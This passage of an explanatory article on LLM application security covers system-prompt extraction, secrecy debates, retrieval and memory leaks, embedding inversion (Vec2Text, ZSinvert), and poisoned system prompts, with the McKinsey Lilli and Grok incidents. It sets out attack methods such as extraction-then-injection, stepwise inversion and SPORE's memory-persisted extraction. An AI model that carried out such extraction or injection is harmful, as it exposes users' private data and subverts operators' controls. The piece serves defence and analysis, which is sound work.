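Fidelity compares the text of the extracted prompt with the original, and functionality compares the answers the two prompts produce. Adversarial utility is the number of percentage points that the extracted prompt adds to the attack success rate (ASR) of a second attack, made after the extraction.

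On chatbots, the prompts ExtraHerO extracted scored an average of 75.1 out of 100 for similarity in meaning to the real prompts, 12.5 points above the best rival. Li and colleagues also had a language model list each real prompt's key terms, such as tool names, roles and constraints, and counted how many appeared in the extracted version. ExtraHerO recovered 30.9% of them on average, compared with 20.0% for the best rival, so most of the specific terms an attacker could use were missing despite the similarity in meaning.

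Some extractions were far better than average. For a warehouse's stock-control bot, ExtraHerO recovered 100% of the key terms, the names of all three tools, and the rule that the bot should forecast demand when fewer than 10 units remain. But the extracted text also included duties that aren't in the real prompt, such as checking supplier reliability and regulatory compliance. These additions didn't lower the score, which only counts the real terms recovered. A real attacker has no original to compare with, so they would have to test which lines are genuine.

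The functionality test for chatbots is fairly weak evidence of copying. Li and colleagues used ten general questions, such as what the chatbot's role is and how it would approach a task. They left out anything that needed tools or specialist abilities so that every chatbot could answer the same questions. Two chatbots could therefore give similar answers even if only one of them could do the work it describes. ExtraHerO's average gain over rival methods was 2.3%.

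The second part of the experiment used six GPT-4o agents that operate a screen, two each for phones, websites and desktop computers. These agents respond by tapping, clicking or typing, so an outsider sees their actions but not the model's full response. The researchers put their questions in visible text on a hostile web page and got the agent to type its answers into a field on the page.

Similarity in meaning ranged from 78.0 to 86.8 across the six agents, but the share of key terms recovered ranged from 4% for SeeAct, a web agent, to 77% for MobileAgent. Li and colleagues attribute SeeAct's low score to its very long tool descriptions, which the much shorter extracted text couldn't cover. They also compared the original agents' actions with those of copies running on the extracted prompts. Most rival methods failed completely, while ExtraHerO's copies reproduced a substantial share of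 the actions. This contrast makes the test better evidence of copying than the chatbots' answers to general questions. The reported 34.3% average gain in functionality on agents is a gain over other extraction methods, not the share of the time the copies worked.

### How much the extracted prompt helps a second attack

For chatbots, the second attack was a prompt injection that tried to make the model print a predetermined sentence. The table compares the attack's success with how much of the system prompt each extraction method had recovered.

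| Source of the extracted prompt | Key terms recovered | Attack success | Adversarial utility (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 13.33% | – |
| output2prompt | 0.34% | 40.67% | 27.34 |
| PRSA | 4.79% | 52.67% | 39.34 |
| Direct requests | 16.53% | 54.00% | 40.67 |
| RememberTheStart | 19.96% | 66.67% | 53.34 |
| T-GPS | 10.38% | 70.67% | 57.34 |
| ExtraHerO | 30.89% | 76.67% | 63.34 |

ExtraHerO's adversarial utility is 63.34 points by Li and colleagues' definition. The 6.0% in their summary of results is only its lead over T-GPS, the next-best method. They also write that even the worst method brought an improvement of 6.67%, which doesn't match the success rates they report. The lowest rate, Output2prompt's, was still 27.34 points above that of the attack without an extracted prompt.

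The output2prompt row makes it doubtful that the leaked information caused the whole rise. That method recovered almost none of the key terms, yet success tripled. Li and colleagues argue that an injection needs only the critical constraints and can work despite errors in the rest. But constraints were among the key terms that output2prompt mostly missed.

The wording of the attack may explain more. Without an extracted prompt, the injection contained an explicit command to disregard the chatbot's instructions, the kind of command that developers train models to resist. With an extracted prompt, the injection dropped that command and presented the set sentence as a simple acknowledgement. The gentler wording could have caused some of the rise, regardless of the text that followed it. Li and colleagues don't report testing the gentler version with an unrelated prompt, which would have separated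 the two effects.

The goal was also trivial. Getting a chatbot to print a harmless sentence does not show that an attacker could get it to issue a refund or disclose another customer's address, because the operator may protect those actions much more strongly.

The agent test is smaller but isolates the effect of the leak much better. A hostile web page tried to make the agent abandon its user's task. When the attacker didn't have the extracted prompt, the page told the agent in ordinary words to finish immediately. When the attacker had it, the page named a specific action from the agent's own list that would end the task. The rest of the wording was the same in both conditions.

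Li and colleagues found that ExtraHerO's prompts made this attack considerably more successful. Their 30.5% figure for agents is again an average improvement over rivals, not a success rate or the gain from having a prompt at all. The attack worked less well on BrowserUse, a web agent, but the researchers could use another leaked tool to send the agent to a dead-end page. This supports SecureFlag's point about tool lists, since an attacker who knows an action's name can replace a vague demand with a command the agent can carry out.

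A simple instruction against disclosure protected the specific terms better than the general meaning. In a separate comparison on chatbots, it reduced ExtraHerO's share of recovered key terms from 49.9% to 14.6%, while similarity in meaning fell only from 81.4 to 72.6. Losing those terms should make an attack based on tool names harder. However, Li and colleagues didn't design ExtraHerO to get past any defence, and a determined attacker would adapt.

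These rates don't carry over directly to current assistants. GPT-4o dates from May 2024, and developers have since trained newer models to resist injections. But newer agents often have more tools, so a leaked tool list can reveal more. The experiment is best read as evidence that a leaked prompt *can* help a later attack, most clearly when the prompt names something the attacker can get the agent to do.

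### Whether to treat the prompt as a secret

OWASP's 2025 entry advises operators not to treat the system prompt as a secret or a security control, mainly because attackers can almost certainly reconstruct many of its rules from the model's ordinary answers. On this view, the weakness is the password in the prompt or the missing check in the refund software, and the leak only helps someone find it.

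OWASP (2026) published the next edition of the list on August 3, with much the same advice. Invicti quotes the recommendation to design "under the assumption that hidden context is discoverable", which now also covers tool descriptions and retrieved policies. In the new entry, exposure matters mainly because it makes other risks worse. For example, a leaked rule makes an injection more precise, and a leaked tool list makes it easier to misuse an agent with too many powers. This gives the leak itself a little more weight than the 2025 entry did, and the agent experiment suggests the change is right.

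SC Media's *OWASP’s playbook for preventing AI data leaks* gives the opposite advice. It tells developers to guard the system prompt as they would an API key, and attributes to OWASP the recommendation to harden prompts like root keys. The article belongs to a series on the 2025 list that SC Media produced with the same OWASP project. It argues that the more hidden the instructions are, the harder it is for attackers to manipulate them or extract secrets.

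A system prompt is harder to keep secret than an API key because the model has to receive it. An application can use an API key without showing it to the model, by having ordinary code make the call. SC Media concedes that there is no guaranteed way to make a language model keep secrets. A leaked prompt is also harder to replace. The retailer can cancel a stolen key and issue another, but if the refund rules stay the same, rewriting the prompt doesn't make them secret again.

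Much of the practical advice in the SC Media article is sound anyway, because it has little to do with secrecy. The article recommends removing developer modes and preventing users from overriding the assistant's basic behaviour. Both measures would make sense even if everyone could read the prompt, as would restricting who can edit it.

The remaining dispute is whether hiding the prompt is worth any effort once the operator has removed passwords from it and enforced the limits in code. It is probably worth a little. An attacker who has to discover the tool names needs more attempts, and each attempt gives the operator a chance to notice the attack. But nobody has shown how long this delays an attacker who adapts, so the operator should not rely on the delay.

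OWASP's argument is less convincing when the harm is copying. It depends on moving anything sensitive out of the prompt, so that a leak reveals nothing important. A company can do this with a password, but not with the wording that makes its assistant good. If that wording is most of what the company sells, the prompt is a commercial secret even though it makes a poor security control, and the company may have to accept that it can't protect the prompt completely.

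### What published prompts show

Anthropic and xAI publish system prompts for their consumer assistants, Claude and Grok. Both companies run large public services, and attackers have good reason to study the published text, but the companies have evidently judged the risk acceptable. This is evidence that an assistant can work safely without keeping its instructions hidden.

Anthropic's and xAI's decisions to publish prompts show that a company can write one that is safe enough to publish, but not that the retailer's prompt is harmless. A company that plans to publish a prompt can write it with readers in mind and leave out passwords, private business rules and other awkward details. It also chooses which text to release. The retailer's prompt may contain refund exceptions that a developer added in a hurry and never expected a customer to read.

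Disclosing a system prompt also does less commercial harm to the company that built the model than to a customer whose main contribution is the prompt. A competitor that copies Claude's published prompt still doesn't have Claude's weights. But if two retailers rent the same model, one that copies the other's prompt gets much closer to the other's product.

The decision to publish a system prompt also doesn't show how much damage a leak would do. To find out how much secrecy prevents, someone would have to compare attacks on similar assistants with public and private prompts. For a private application, the retailer can learn more by imagining that its own prompt will appear online tomorrow. If the prompt contains the database password, the retailer would have to change the password tonight. If the refund limit in the prompt is the only safeguard, it would have to add a check to the refund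 software. If the software already enforces the limit, the retailer might expect a few more claims for $195.

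## How retrieved documents, stored vectors and memories leak

Although a company can write a system prompt that it wouldn't mind publishing, only some people are allowed to read its internal documents and customer notes. The archive that holds the originals usually enforces these permissions, but the copies that an AI application searches often aren't protected by them.

### Retrieval with the wrong access rights

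Suppose the retailer's document store contains a guide for its fraud team as well as the public returns policy. According to the guide, staff review any account with more than four returns in 90 days. Only the fraud team can open the guide in the company archive, but the support assistant searches through a service account (a login that belongs to software), which can read everything.

A customer asks why her refund is taking so long. The fraud guide discusses delayed refunds at length, so it scores 0.93 for similarity to her question, above the returns policy at 0.88. The application puts both into the context, and the assistant explains that accounts with more than four returns in 90 days go to manual review. The customer has now learned the fraud team's threshold by asking an ordinary question.

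A similarity score contains no information about permission. Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, write out the condition that such a search lacks. For a question *q*, a user *u* and a document collection *D*, a secure search returns only

{d ∈ D : relevance(q, d) > θ and P(u, d) = permit}

Here θ is the minimum relevance and *P* is the access policy. The retailer's application checks the first condition but not the second. The policy must also depend on the customer, *u*, because the service account would pass every check.

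Arceo and Narsing, of the software company Red Hat, tested document stores shared by several tenants, such as departments or client companies. Without a permission check, retrieval leaked another tenant's data in 98% to 100% of their probes. This rate is unsurprising because an unfiltered search doesn't favor the user's own documents, and it reflects missing access control rather than an attacker's skill.

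Some applications fetch the best matches first and check permissions afterwards. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of research on protecting RAG systems, reports that this order still exposed unauthorized context in 86.1% of basic queries in a 2026 study by Namboothiri. The survey counts that result as a measure of what the search lets through, not of what users read in the answers.

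A model may receive a restricted passage without repeating it, so *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) scores retrieval and generation separately. An attack may retrieve a wide range of passages but fail to get the model to quote them, or retrieve little and get much of it repeated. An operator can't predict which passages the model will use, so the OWASP AI Exchange advises assuming that any retrieved passage can end up in the answer.

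Tools can cause the same failure. Arceo and Narsing note that agents often call tools with their own credentials instead of the user's. If the retailer's order lookup accepts any order number from the assistant, a customer can look up somebody else's order. Long conversations are also a risk, because a passage fetched on the first turn stays in the context. An employee who leaves the fraud team halfway through a conversation can keep asking about the guide unless the application checks their access again.

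Checking the user's access rights is not enough if somebody else will read the answer. In *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control*, Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) describe an employee, Alice, who uses an assistant to draft a reply to Bob's email. The application retrieves documents that Alice may read. Instructions hidden in Bob's email make the assistant encode confidential details in a reply that looks ordinary. The researchers report that such attacks can succeed even when people review both the email and the draft. EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, also began with an email.

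Bhatt and colleagues conclude that the application should retrieve only what every recipient is allowed to read. At the retailer, Bob could be a supplier who wants to know what a competitor charges. An employee in purchasing is allowed to see both suppliers' prices, so if the application checked only her access rights, the competitor's price list could end up in the draft.

### Copies outside the archive

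The application copies the fraud guide from the archive into the vector store to make it searchable. The copy doesn't keep the archive's permissions unless somebody recreates them in the vector store. An intruder who obtains the vector store's password can then read the guide without accessing the archive.

An intruder usually needs no special technique to read the passages in a vector store, because most stores keep the plain text of each passage next to its embedding. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) describes companies that separate the two by sending only embeddings to an outside database service. The service returns the position of the best match, and the application looks up the passage on the company's own servers. An intruder at the service would find only lists of numbers.

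Morris and colleagues showed that an attacker can often turn stored vectors back into the original text, a technique called embedding inversion. Many developers have regarded these vectors as safe to share.

### How embedding inversion works

An embedding model can't run in reverse. But an attacker with access to the model can embed any text they like and check how close the result comes to a stolen vector. For a stolen embedding *e* and an embedding model φ, they look for the text

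x̂ = argmaxₓ cos(φ(x), e)

where cos is the same cosine similarity that retrieval uses, and argmax means the text *x* with the highest score. When the retailer's application searches, it already has all the candidate texts. The attacker has to write them. A score of exactly 1 almost certainly means that the guess is right, because two different texts rarely share an embedding.

Trying every possible text would take far too long, so Morris and colleagues trained two models to make good guesses. Their method, Vec2Text, works in rounds:

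1. The first model, which has learned from millions of passages and their embeddings, writes an initial guess from the stolen vector.
2. The attacker embeds the guess and measures how far it lies from the stolen vector.
3. The second model receives both vectors, the difference between them and the text of the guess, and writes a corrected version.
4. The attacker embeds the correction and repeats the process, up to 50 times in the experiments.

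In one example, the hidden text was a Wikipedia sentence about Nabo Gass, a German painter and glass artist. The first guess got his name right but his birth date and town wrong, and scored 0.85. The second had the right year and both professions. The third was missing only a comma, and the fourth matched the text exactly.

Most of Vec2Text's exact recoveries depend on embedding each guess and comparing it with the stolen vector. After 50 rounds, a version that did this recovered 52.0% of passages exactly. A version that corrected the text without this feedback recovered 4.2%.

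### How much text comes back

Morris and colleagues exactly recovered 92% of 32-token passages (roughly two dozen words each) from embeddings made with GTR-base, a model anyone can download. They used a wider search that follows several candidate corrections at once. On OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, the rate was 60.9% for passages of about 32 tokens and 8.0% for passages of about 81 tokens.

Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, repeated the GTR-base test with the published models and got 94%. They also found that an inversion model works best on texts of the length it was trained on. The only published model for ada-002 was trained on passages of up to 128 tokens, and it recovered 4.8% of the 32-token texts. Morris and colleagues had used a separate, unreleased model for short texts.

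In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) trained Vec2Text for newer commercial embedding models and tested it on texts of 60 to 80 characters.

| Test | Embedding model | Text | Exact recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | GTR-base | Wikipedia, 32 tokens | 92.0% |
| Morris and colleagues | OpenAI ada-002 | Web passages, about 32 tokens | 60.9% |
| Morris and colleagues | OpenAI ada-002 | Web passages, about 81 tokens | 8.0% |
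| Elaasar and Lopes | OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | General instructions | 24.5% |
| Elaasar and Lopes | OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | Health-related instructions | 47.4% |
| Elaasar and Lopes | GTR-base | General instructions | 11.1% |

The lower rates in the newer test don't mean that newer embeddings are safer, because Elaasar and Lopes allowed only five rounds of correction and followed one candidate at a time. Under those limits, OpenAI's newer model was easier to invert than GTR-base, which reached 11.1%. The health-related instructions may have scored higher because many of them start the same way, for example by asking for the symptoms of a disease. Elaasar and Lopes used one training run per model and give no margins of error, so small differences in their results mean little.

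An attacker often doesn't need the exact text. Morris and colleagues also inverted embeddings of hospital notes in which invented names replaced the patients' real ones. They recovered only 26% of the notes word for word but 89% of the full names. Seputis and colleagues tried to recover passwords from a 2015 leak, which have little meaning for an embedding to capture. They recovered 36% of the easy passwords and 4% of the hard ones from ada-002 embeddings, but none from GTR-base embeddings.

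The retailer's policy documents are probably better protected than its customer notes because they are longer. Morris and colleagues didn't test passages longer than 128 tokens, and many applications embed longer ones. A note saying that a named customer returned a faulty speaker and prefers store credit fits within 32 tokens.

### Inversion without training for the target

An attacker has to train Vec2Text separately for each embedding model. Morris and colleagues needed about two days on four graphics processors to train their slowest model. Embedding five million passages through OpenAI for the training data cost only about $35 at 2023 prices.

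*Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) removed the need for separate training for each embedding model. Its method, ZSinvert, uses an ordinary language model to propose the next words of a sentence. It embeds each partial sentence, keeps the 30 closest to the stolen vector, and extends those. After completing a sentence, ZSinvert prompts the language model for similar ones and searches again from there. A correction model then combines the candidates into a text closer to the original. Zhang and colleagues trained the correction model once, on results from a single embedding model, and it also worked on three others. Reconstructing a passage took about 90 seconds on one graphics processor.

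ZSinvert recovers the meaning more reliably than the wording. On a scale where 100 means all the words match, its reconstructions of 32-token web passages scored between 50 and 60. One reconstruction reworded a statement that removing a 45-foot tree costs around $450, but got both numbers right. An attacker could recover a customer's refund amount in the same way.

Zhang and colleagues also inverted embeddings of real emails from the energy company Enron. GPT-4 judged whether each reconstruction leaked any information about the original email, and found that 82% to 92% did, depending on the embedding model. This probably overstates the danger, because a reconstruction that only got the topic right could count as a leak.

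ZSinvert still has to query the embedding model that produced the stolen vectors. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026), which also compares more recent methods, finds that every reconstruction attack on its list needs either that access or a set of leaked texts with their embeddings. Access is easy to get if the retailer uses a commercial model, because the attacker can open an account with the same provider. The attacker also has to work out which model the retailer used, but the length of the vectors narrows the choice. For example, vectors from GTR-base contain 768 numbers, and those from Mistral's mistral-embed contain 1,024.

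A private embedding model would be harder to attack, but its embeddings may still leak information. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) translated embeddings from an unknown model into the format of a known one, without access to the unknown model or any matching texts. The translations were good enough to classify the documents and infer some of their attributes. This reveals less than recovering sentences would, but it could be enough for an attacker who only wants to know, for example, which customers complained about a medical device.

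### The cost of adding noise

One defence is to add a small random number to every position in a stored embedding. Morris and colleagues measured how this affects search quality and Vec2Text's reconstructions, using GTR-base embeddings. They scored search quality from 0 to 1 and the overlap between the reconstructed and original text from 0 to 100.

| Noise level | Search quality | Overlap with the original |
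|---|---|---|
| None | 0.302 | 80.4 |
| 0.001 | 0.302 | 72.3 |
| 0.01 | 0.296 | 10.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.1 |

Adding noise at a level of 0.01 seems worthwhile, because the search loses only about 2% of its quality while Vec2Text loses most of its accuracy. Ten times as much noise makes the search useless.

This trade-off does not hold against ZSinvert. With noise of 0.01 on GTR-base embeddings, its reconstructions scored 53.8, compared with 54.4 without noise. Zhang and colleagues found that the scores fell substantially only at the noise level that ruins the search. This is probably because Vec2Text relies on fine differences between vectors, while ZSinvert can work from their general direction, which the retailer's search also needs.

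Seputis and colleagues tested rounding as an alternative to noise. They stored each number in the embedding as one of 256 values (8 bits). On one collection of documents, the overlap fell from 59.1 to 19.0 and search quality stayed at 0.281. On another, the overlap fell only from 35.9 to 27.3. They tested rounding only against Vec2Text, and the noise results give reason to doubt that it would stop an attack that searches for the text's meaning.

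### "Only the embeddings leaked"

According to the OWASP AI Exchange, organisations often rate an exposed vector store as low severity because "only the embeddings leaked" and the source documents are encrypted elsewhere. It advises treating the source text as exposed if the vectors can be converted back into text.

The rating can have legal consequences. Article 33 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, requires an organisation to report a breach of personal data to the authorities unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. An incident team that considers the vectors meaningless may decide there is nothing to report, but OWASP points out that this assessment changes if the vectors can be inverted.

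A low rating would be fine if a thief copied only the vectors for the retailer's public returns policy. It would be hard to defend for the customer notes, which are short, contain names and were probably embedded with a commercial model. For cases in between, the team has to consider how long the passages were and who can query the embedding model. The team should also allow for better attacks in future, because the thief can keep the vectors until one appears.

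### Memories returned to the wrong person

A customer tells the support assistant that she is buying headphones as a surprise for her husband and wants them delivered to her office. The assistant saves a note of this, without her customer number, in a memory store that all customers share. A week later her husband asks whether any headphones are on their way to the family. His question is close in meaning to the note, so the application retrieves the note, and the assistant mentions the delivery to the office.

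A customer number on each note would prevent this, as long as the application checks it during the search. The number can still get lost later, for example if the assistant condenses several customers' notes into one summary. The summary would contain facts from all of them, so labeling it with one customer's number would be wrong.

Liu (2026), in *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory*, measured how often a shared memory brings up facts for the wrong people. Liu generated 10,000 artificial histories in which an assistant talks with several people, sometimes in a group and sometimes individually. Only the people present when somebody stated a fact had a right to see it. When the software retrieved memories by relevance alone, 82% of the contexts contained at least one fact that somebody present had no right to see. When it admitted only facts that everyone present had a right to see, none of the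 200,000 contexts contained such a fact.

With the restriction, the share of relevant permitted facts that reached the context also rose by 30 percentage points, because forbidden facts no longer took up places among the five retrieved memories.

The 82% depends on Liu's histories, which deliberately included similar facts about other people. A real memory with fewer near-matches would probably leak less often. The figure also counts what entered the context, as the RAG measurements do. In the answers themselves, the model gave one person's fact in place of another's only seven times, too few for Liu to confirm that the restriction reduced such mix-ups. That count doesn't cover every way an answer could reveal a forbidden fact.

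An attacker can deliberately try to extract what an agent has stored in memory. *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (2025) presents MEXTRA, an attack that uses specially written prompts to make an agent reveal stored records. Attackers can adapt it to how much they know about the agent. The researchers demonstrated it on agents that stored all users' records together, and they expect separate memories for each user and session to limit the damage.

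Storing each user's memories separately doesn't help if the agent itself sends them to an outsider. Agents often include remembered details in their requests to tools. *Isolated but Exposed* (2026) describes SPORE, an attack in which a malicious tool collects a user's memories from these requests without breaking into another user's store. Platforms limit the number of tool calls, so SPORE also saves instructions in memory to restart the extraction later, even in a new session. The retailer could store every customer's notes separately and still leak them through a delivery-tracking tool that requests more than an order number.

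## How a rewritten system prompt changes an application

An outsider who can read the retailer's stored system prompt learns the refund limit, and one who can also edit the prompt can change that limit. Because the application sends the prompt with every request, an edit can take effect for all customers at their next message, without retraining the model.

### Where operators keep system prompts

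Some teams write the system prompt into the application's source code, so changing it usually requires a colleague's review and a new release, as with other code. This is slow for text that people adjust every few days, and the employee who knows, for example, the refund rules may not be a programmer. Other companies keep the prompt in a database or a configuration service (a central store of settings that running programs look up) and give staff a web page for editing it.

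| Where the prompt is | Who can normally change it | When a change takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | Developers, usually after review | At the next release |
| Database | Staff with an editing page, and any program whose login can write to that table | At the next request |
| Configuration service | Administrators and release tools | When the application next reloads its settings |
| Instruction file in a software project | Anyone who can change the project, or the author of a file copied from the web | When the coding agent next reads the file |

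The vendor Aguardic calls the editing pages high-value targets, but programs with write access are just as important and easier to overlook. If the retailer's application saves customer notes in the same database as the prompt, using a login that can write to every table, a flaw in the note-saving code may also let an attacker change the prompt. According to *System Prompt Poisoning* (Guo and Cai, 2025), an attacker can also exploit a flaw in an outside library that handles the application's conversations, intercept traffic on its way to the model, or distribute an application with a hostile prompt already in it.

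### One changed line

Suppose the retailer keeps the prompt in a database, and somebody adds a zero to the refund limit, letting the assistant grant up to $2,000. A customer who asks a minute later for $900 back on a laptop can get it without an employee seeing the request. A customer halfway through a conversation gets the new limit too, unless the application reuses the copy of the prompt it loaded when the session began. If the refund software itself rejects anything over $200, the $900 refund still fails.

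Other edits face no such check. A new line could tell the assistant to send anyone waiting for a refund to a page on another website to enter their card details. The assistant only has to write a sentence, so the refund software isn't involved, and customers read the advice in the retailer's own chat window. If the retailer restores the old text, the next answer will follow it, but by then the thief has some card numbers, and notes the assistant saved in the meantime may still contain the false address.

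### What CodeWall reached in McKinsey's Lilli

Lilli is the consulting firm McKinsey's internal AI platform, which more than 43,000 employees can use to search company research and prepare client work. CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, published on March 9, 2026, describes how an AI agent broke into Lilli on February 28 without a password. CodeWall sells automated security testing, so the post is also an advertisement. Its founder, Paul Price, is its only employee, according to the Financial Times' *McKinsey rushes to fix AI system after hacker exposes flaws*.

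The agent started from public documentation for more than 200 endpoints, the addresses at which Lilli's software accepts requests. Twenty-two didn't require a login, and one of those saved users' search queries to the database. A request to it consisted of field names and values, such as a field called "query" with the value "market size". The application passed the values to the database separately, as a parameterized query should, but it pasted the field names directly into the database command. A caller could therefore put part of a command in place of a field name, a form of SQL injection. The database's error messages repeated the field names. CodeWall says the agent used these messages to work out the command's structure over 15 attempts, until real data came back.

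By this account, the agent gained read and write access to the entire production database within two hours. The database held 46.5 million chat messages and 57,000 user accounts. The agent also found 95 configurations for 12 types of model. These included system prompts, stored in the same database, that set out how Lilli should answer and what it should refuse.

According to CodeWall's post, an attacker could have rewritten those prompts with one database command in one web request. Lilli might then have given consultants skewed financial advice, or included confidential details in answers that they would paste into client documents. The post doesn't claim that the agent changed a prompt or tried to, and nobody else has reported an altered one.

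Some retellings lost this distinction. Wharton's *Two Early 2026 AI Exposures* (2026) describes the 95 configurations as 95 writable system prompts. The original figure counts prompts and model settings together, with no separate number for prompts, and the only support for "writable" is the general claim about the database. An injection flaw alone doesn't prove that claim. Whether an attacker who can tamper with a command that saves search queries can also rewrite another table depends on whether the database accepts an additional command in the same request and on which tables the application's login may change. CodeWall published neither the command nor the result of a test write.

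McKinsey (2026) replied on March 11, confirming the vulnerability and saying it had fixed it within hours. It added that an investigation with an outside forensics firm had found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorized party accessed client data. The reply didn't mention prompts. A person close to McKinsey told the Financial Times that Lilli stored the 728,000 files on CodeWall's list separately and that they were "never at risk". By this account, the agent saw only the files' names.

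Kiledjian (2026), in *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform*, considers the flaw credible but its reported scope unproven. CodeWall's post contains no screenshots or sample commands, and it leaves unclear whether the agent retrieved 46.5 million messages or only read a row count. Kiledjian distinguishes data the agent could have reached from data it opened or copied out. CodeWall mostly describes the former and McKinsey's reply concerns the latter, so they could both be telling the truth. D'Angelo, in *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure*, also finds that the public record supports the type of flaw but not every number.

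Price told The Stack that McKinsey's team had proofread and amended the post before both sides agreed on a publication date. If so, McKinsey had a chance to object to the figures, which counts in CodeWall's favour, but McKinsey has not endorsed them.

The safest conclusion is D'Angelo's: when prompts are ordinary rows in an application's database, anyone who can write to the database can change the model's behaviour without releasing code. This is true whether or not this particular agent could have done so.

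### Whether an edited prompt leaves a trace

According to CodeWall, a modified prompt "leaves no log trail". Kiledjian calls this too absolute, because whether there is a trail depends on whether the database records changes and whether the operator keeps earlier versions.

The evidence left by the change to the retailer's refund limit depends on what the retailer records. The web server's log probably shows that a request arrived at two o'clock, but it may not include the contents. If the retailer has switched on database auditing, the audit log contains the command and the login that ran it. An intruder who came in through the application would appear under the application's login, like thousands of legitimate writes, so an investigator would have to notice that the search function has no reason to touch the prompt table. Without auditing, the investigator can compare the current prompt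 with last night's backup, which still has the old limit, but this reveals only the edit and not who made it. If the retailer logs the full context of each request, every entry after two o'clock contains the new limit of $2,000.

CodeWall's claim is closer to the truth for monitoring tools that watch a server's files and programs. The edit changes no files and restarts no programs, so these tools don't detect it. In a database without auditing or version history, the new text overwrites the old. CodeWall also says that companies rarely keep version histories of their prompts, which may well be true, but it gives no figures.

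Neither side has said what Lilli's database recorded. No one has reported an edit, but a company without records of edits might not be able to tell whether one had occurred.

### The edits to Grok's prompt

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, answers users publicly on the social network X. In February 2025, it briefly disregarded sources that said Musk and Donald Trump were spreading misinformation. xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin blamed a prompt change that an employee had made without approval, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* recounts.

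The second edit came on May 14, 2025, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, and every request then included the altered prompt. Users who asked about a baseball player's salary or how many times HBO had renamed its streaming service got answers about an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory. When users objected, Grok apologized and then returned to the subject, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025).

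In a statement that VentureBeat reprints, xAI said the edit had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and that whoever made it had circumvented the code review for prompt changes. xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub and to add checks to stop employees from changing them without review. It also announced a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. It didn't name the person who made the edit, quote the altered line or explain how they had avoided review.

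Grok's own explanations don't fill these gaps. In several replies it claimed to have instructions to treat the genocide as real, but it denied being programmed to promote the idea when CNBC asked. It later blamed a "rogue employee", an explanation it could have taken from the news.

The edit may have affected more than its intended topic. On May 15 Grok cast doubt on the established figure of six million Jews murdered in the Holocaust. The Decoder suggests a link, because the temporary prompt reportedly told Grok to be sceptical of "mainstream narratives" in general. But the text of that prompt came from Grok itself, and xAI hadn't confirmed the link when the article appeared.

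Outsiders also can't assume that every shift in Grok's answers comes from the prompt. In tests in April 2025, Grok no longer described Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation, although xAI said the prompt was unchanged. The Decoder infers that xAI may also use other controls, such as further training. Grok's strange answers about South Africa were good reason to suspect a prompt edit, but outsiders couldn't be sure of one until xAI admitted it.

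### An insider's edit and an intruder's

An employee who edits a prompt with the company's own tools normally uses a personal login, so the company can find out who made the change. An intruder who gets in through a faulty endpoint uses the application's login, so the log records only the program. Closing the 22 open endpoints at McKinsey would keep out such an intruder but wouldn't stop a consultant or developer who already had write access. A review rule covers only changes that people submit for review, so it wouldn't stop someone who writes directly to the database.

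The two also differ in how much they need to hide. The change to Grok's prompt produced absurd answers in public, and a *New York Times* reporter documented them the same day. An intruder in a tool like Lilli would have reason to be more careful, and their edits would be harder to notice because each consultant sees mainly their own conversations and a slightly too optimistic valuation looks like an ordinary mistake. An employee could be just as subtle, and we can't tell from either case how many edits have gone unnoticed.

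### Experiments with poisoned system prompts

Guo and Cai tested what an attacker can do once they can write to the system prompt. They call an edit an attack if there is a set *X* of user messages for which

f(sᵖ, x) ≠ f(sᵗ, x) for every x in X

Here sᵗ is the original prompt, sᵖ is the poisoned one, and f gives the model's answer to the message x. Taken literally, the condition is too loose, because *X* may contain a single message and any difference in the answers counts. Even correcting a typo in the assistant's greeting would meet it. In practice, the researchers looked for worse or harmful answers across many messages.

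The researchers tried three kinds of edit. The most direct gives the model an order, such as lowering every score by 0.3 in a task that rates how positive a sentence is. Another puts wrong answers in the worked examples that many system prompts contain. The researchers tested the altered examples in separate requests and within longer sessions.

The third kind corrupts the reasoning in the examples but leaves the answers correct. In one example, 9.8 is said to be greater than 9.7 because 8 is greater than 7. The answer is right, but the method treats the digits after the point as whole numbers, and a model that copies it will answer that 7.18 is greater than 7.8. An employee who checks only the answers in the prompt will find nothing wrong.

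The tests covered GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and two sizes of DeepSeek-R1. The tasks were rating emotions, classifying spam, finding vulnerabilities in code, logical reasoning and comparing decimal numbers. Direct orders were highly effective in every combination. False examples worked mainly on messages that resembled them. They worked better in long sessions, where the model's earlier wrong answers stayed in the context. Corrupted reasoning worked less reliably. The larger R1 model sometimes detected inconsistencies between the steps and hesitated, while the smaller one often failed to follow the faulty method.

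Users could do little to counter a rewritten system prompt. Asking DeepSeek-V3 to think step by step didn't undo the corrupted reasoning. In the number task, only a message that spelled out the correct procedure did, and users could write one only if they already knew how to do the task.

Guo and Cai graded each combination as highly, partly or not effective and gave no success rates, so an operator can't learn from their results how often an edit would work. The models they tested are also old. Still, the success of direct orders probably carries over to newer models, because developers train models to follow the operator's prompt and the attacker doesn't have to trick them. Guo and Cai also assume that the attacker already has write access, and getting it is the hard part.

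### Altered instruction files in coding tools

Inserting hostile text into the instructions can be much easier with coding agents. Agents such as Cursor and Claude Code read rule files, often named AGENTS.md or .cursorrules, that tell them how to write code for a project. Developers often download these files from public collections instead of writing their own. An attacker can add a few hostile lines to a useful file and publish it for developers to download.

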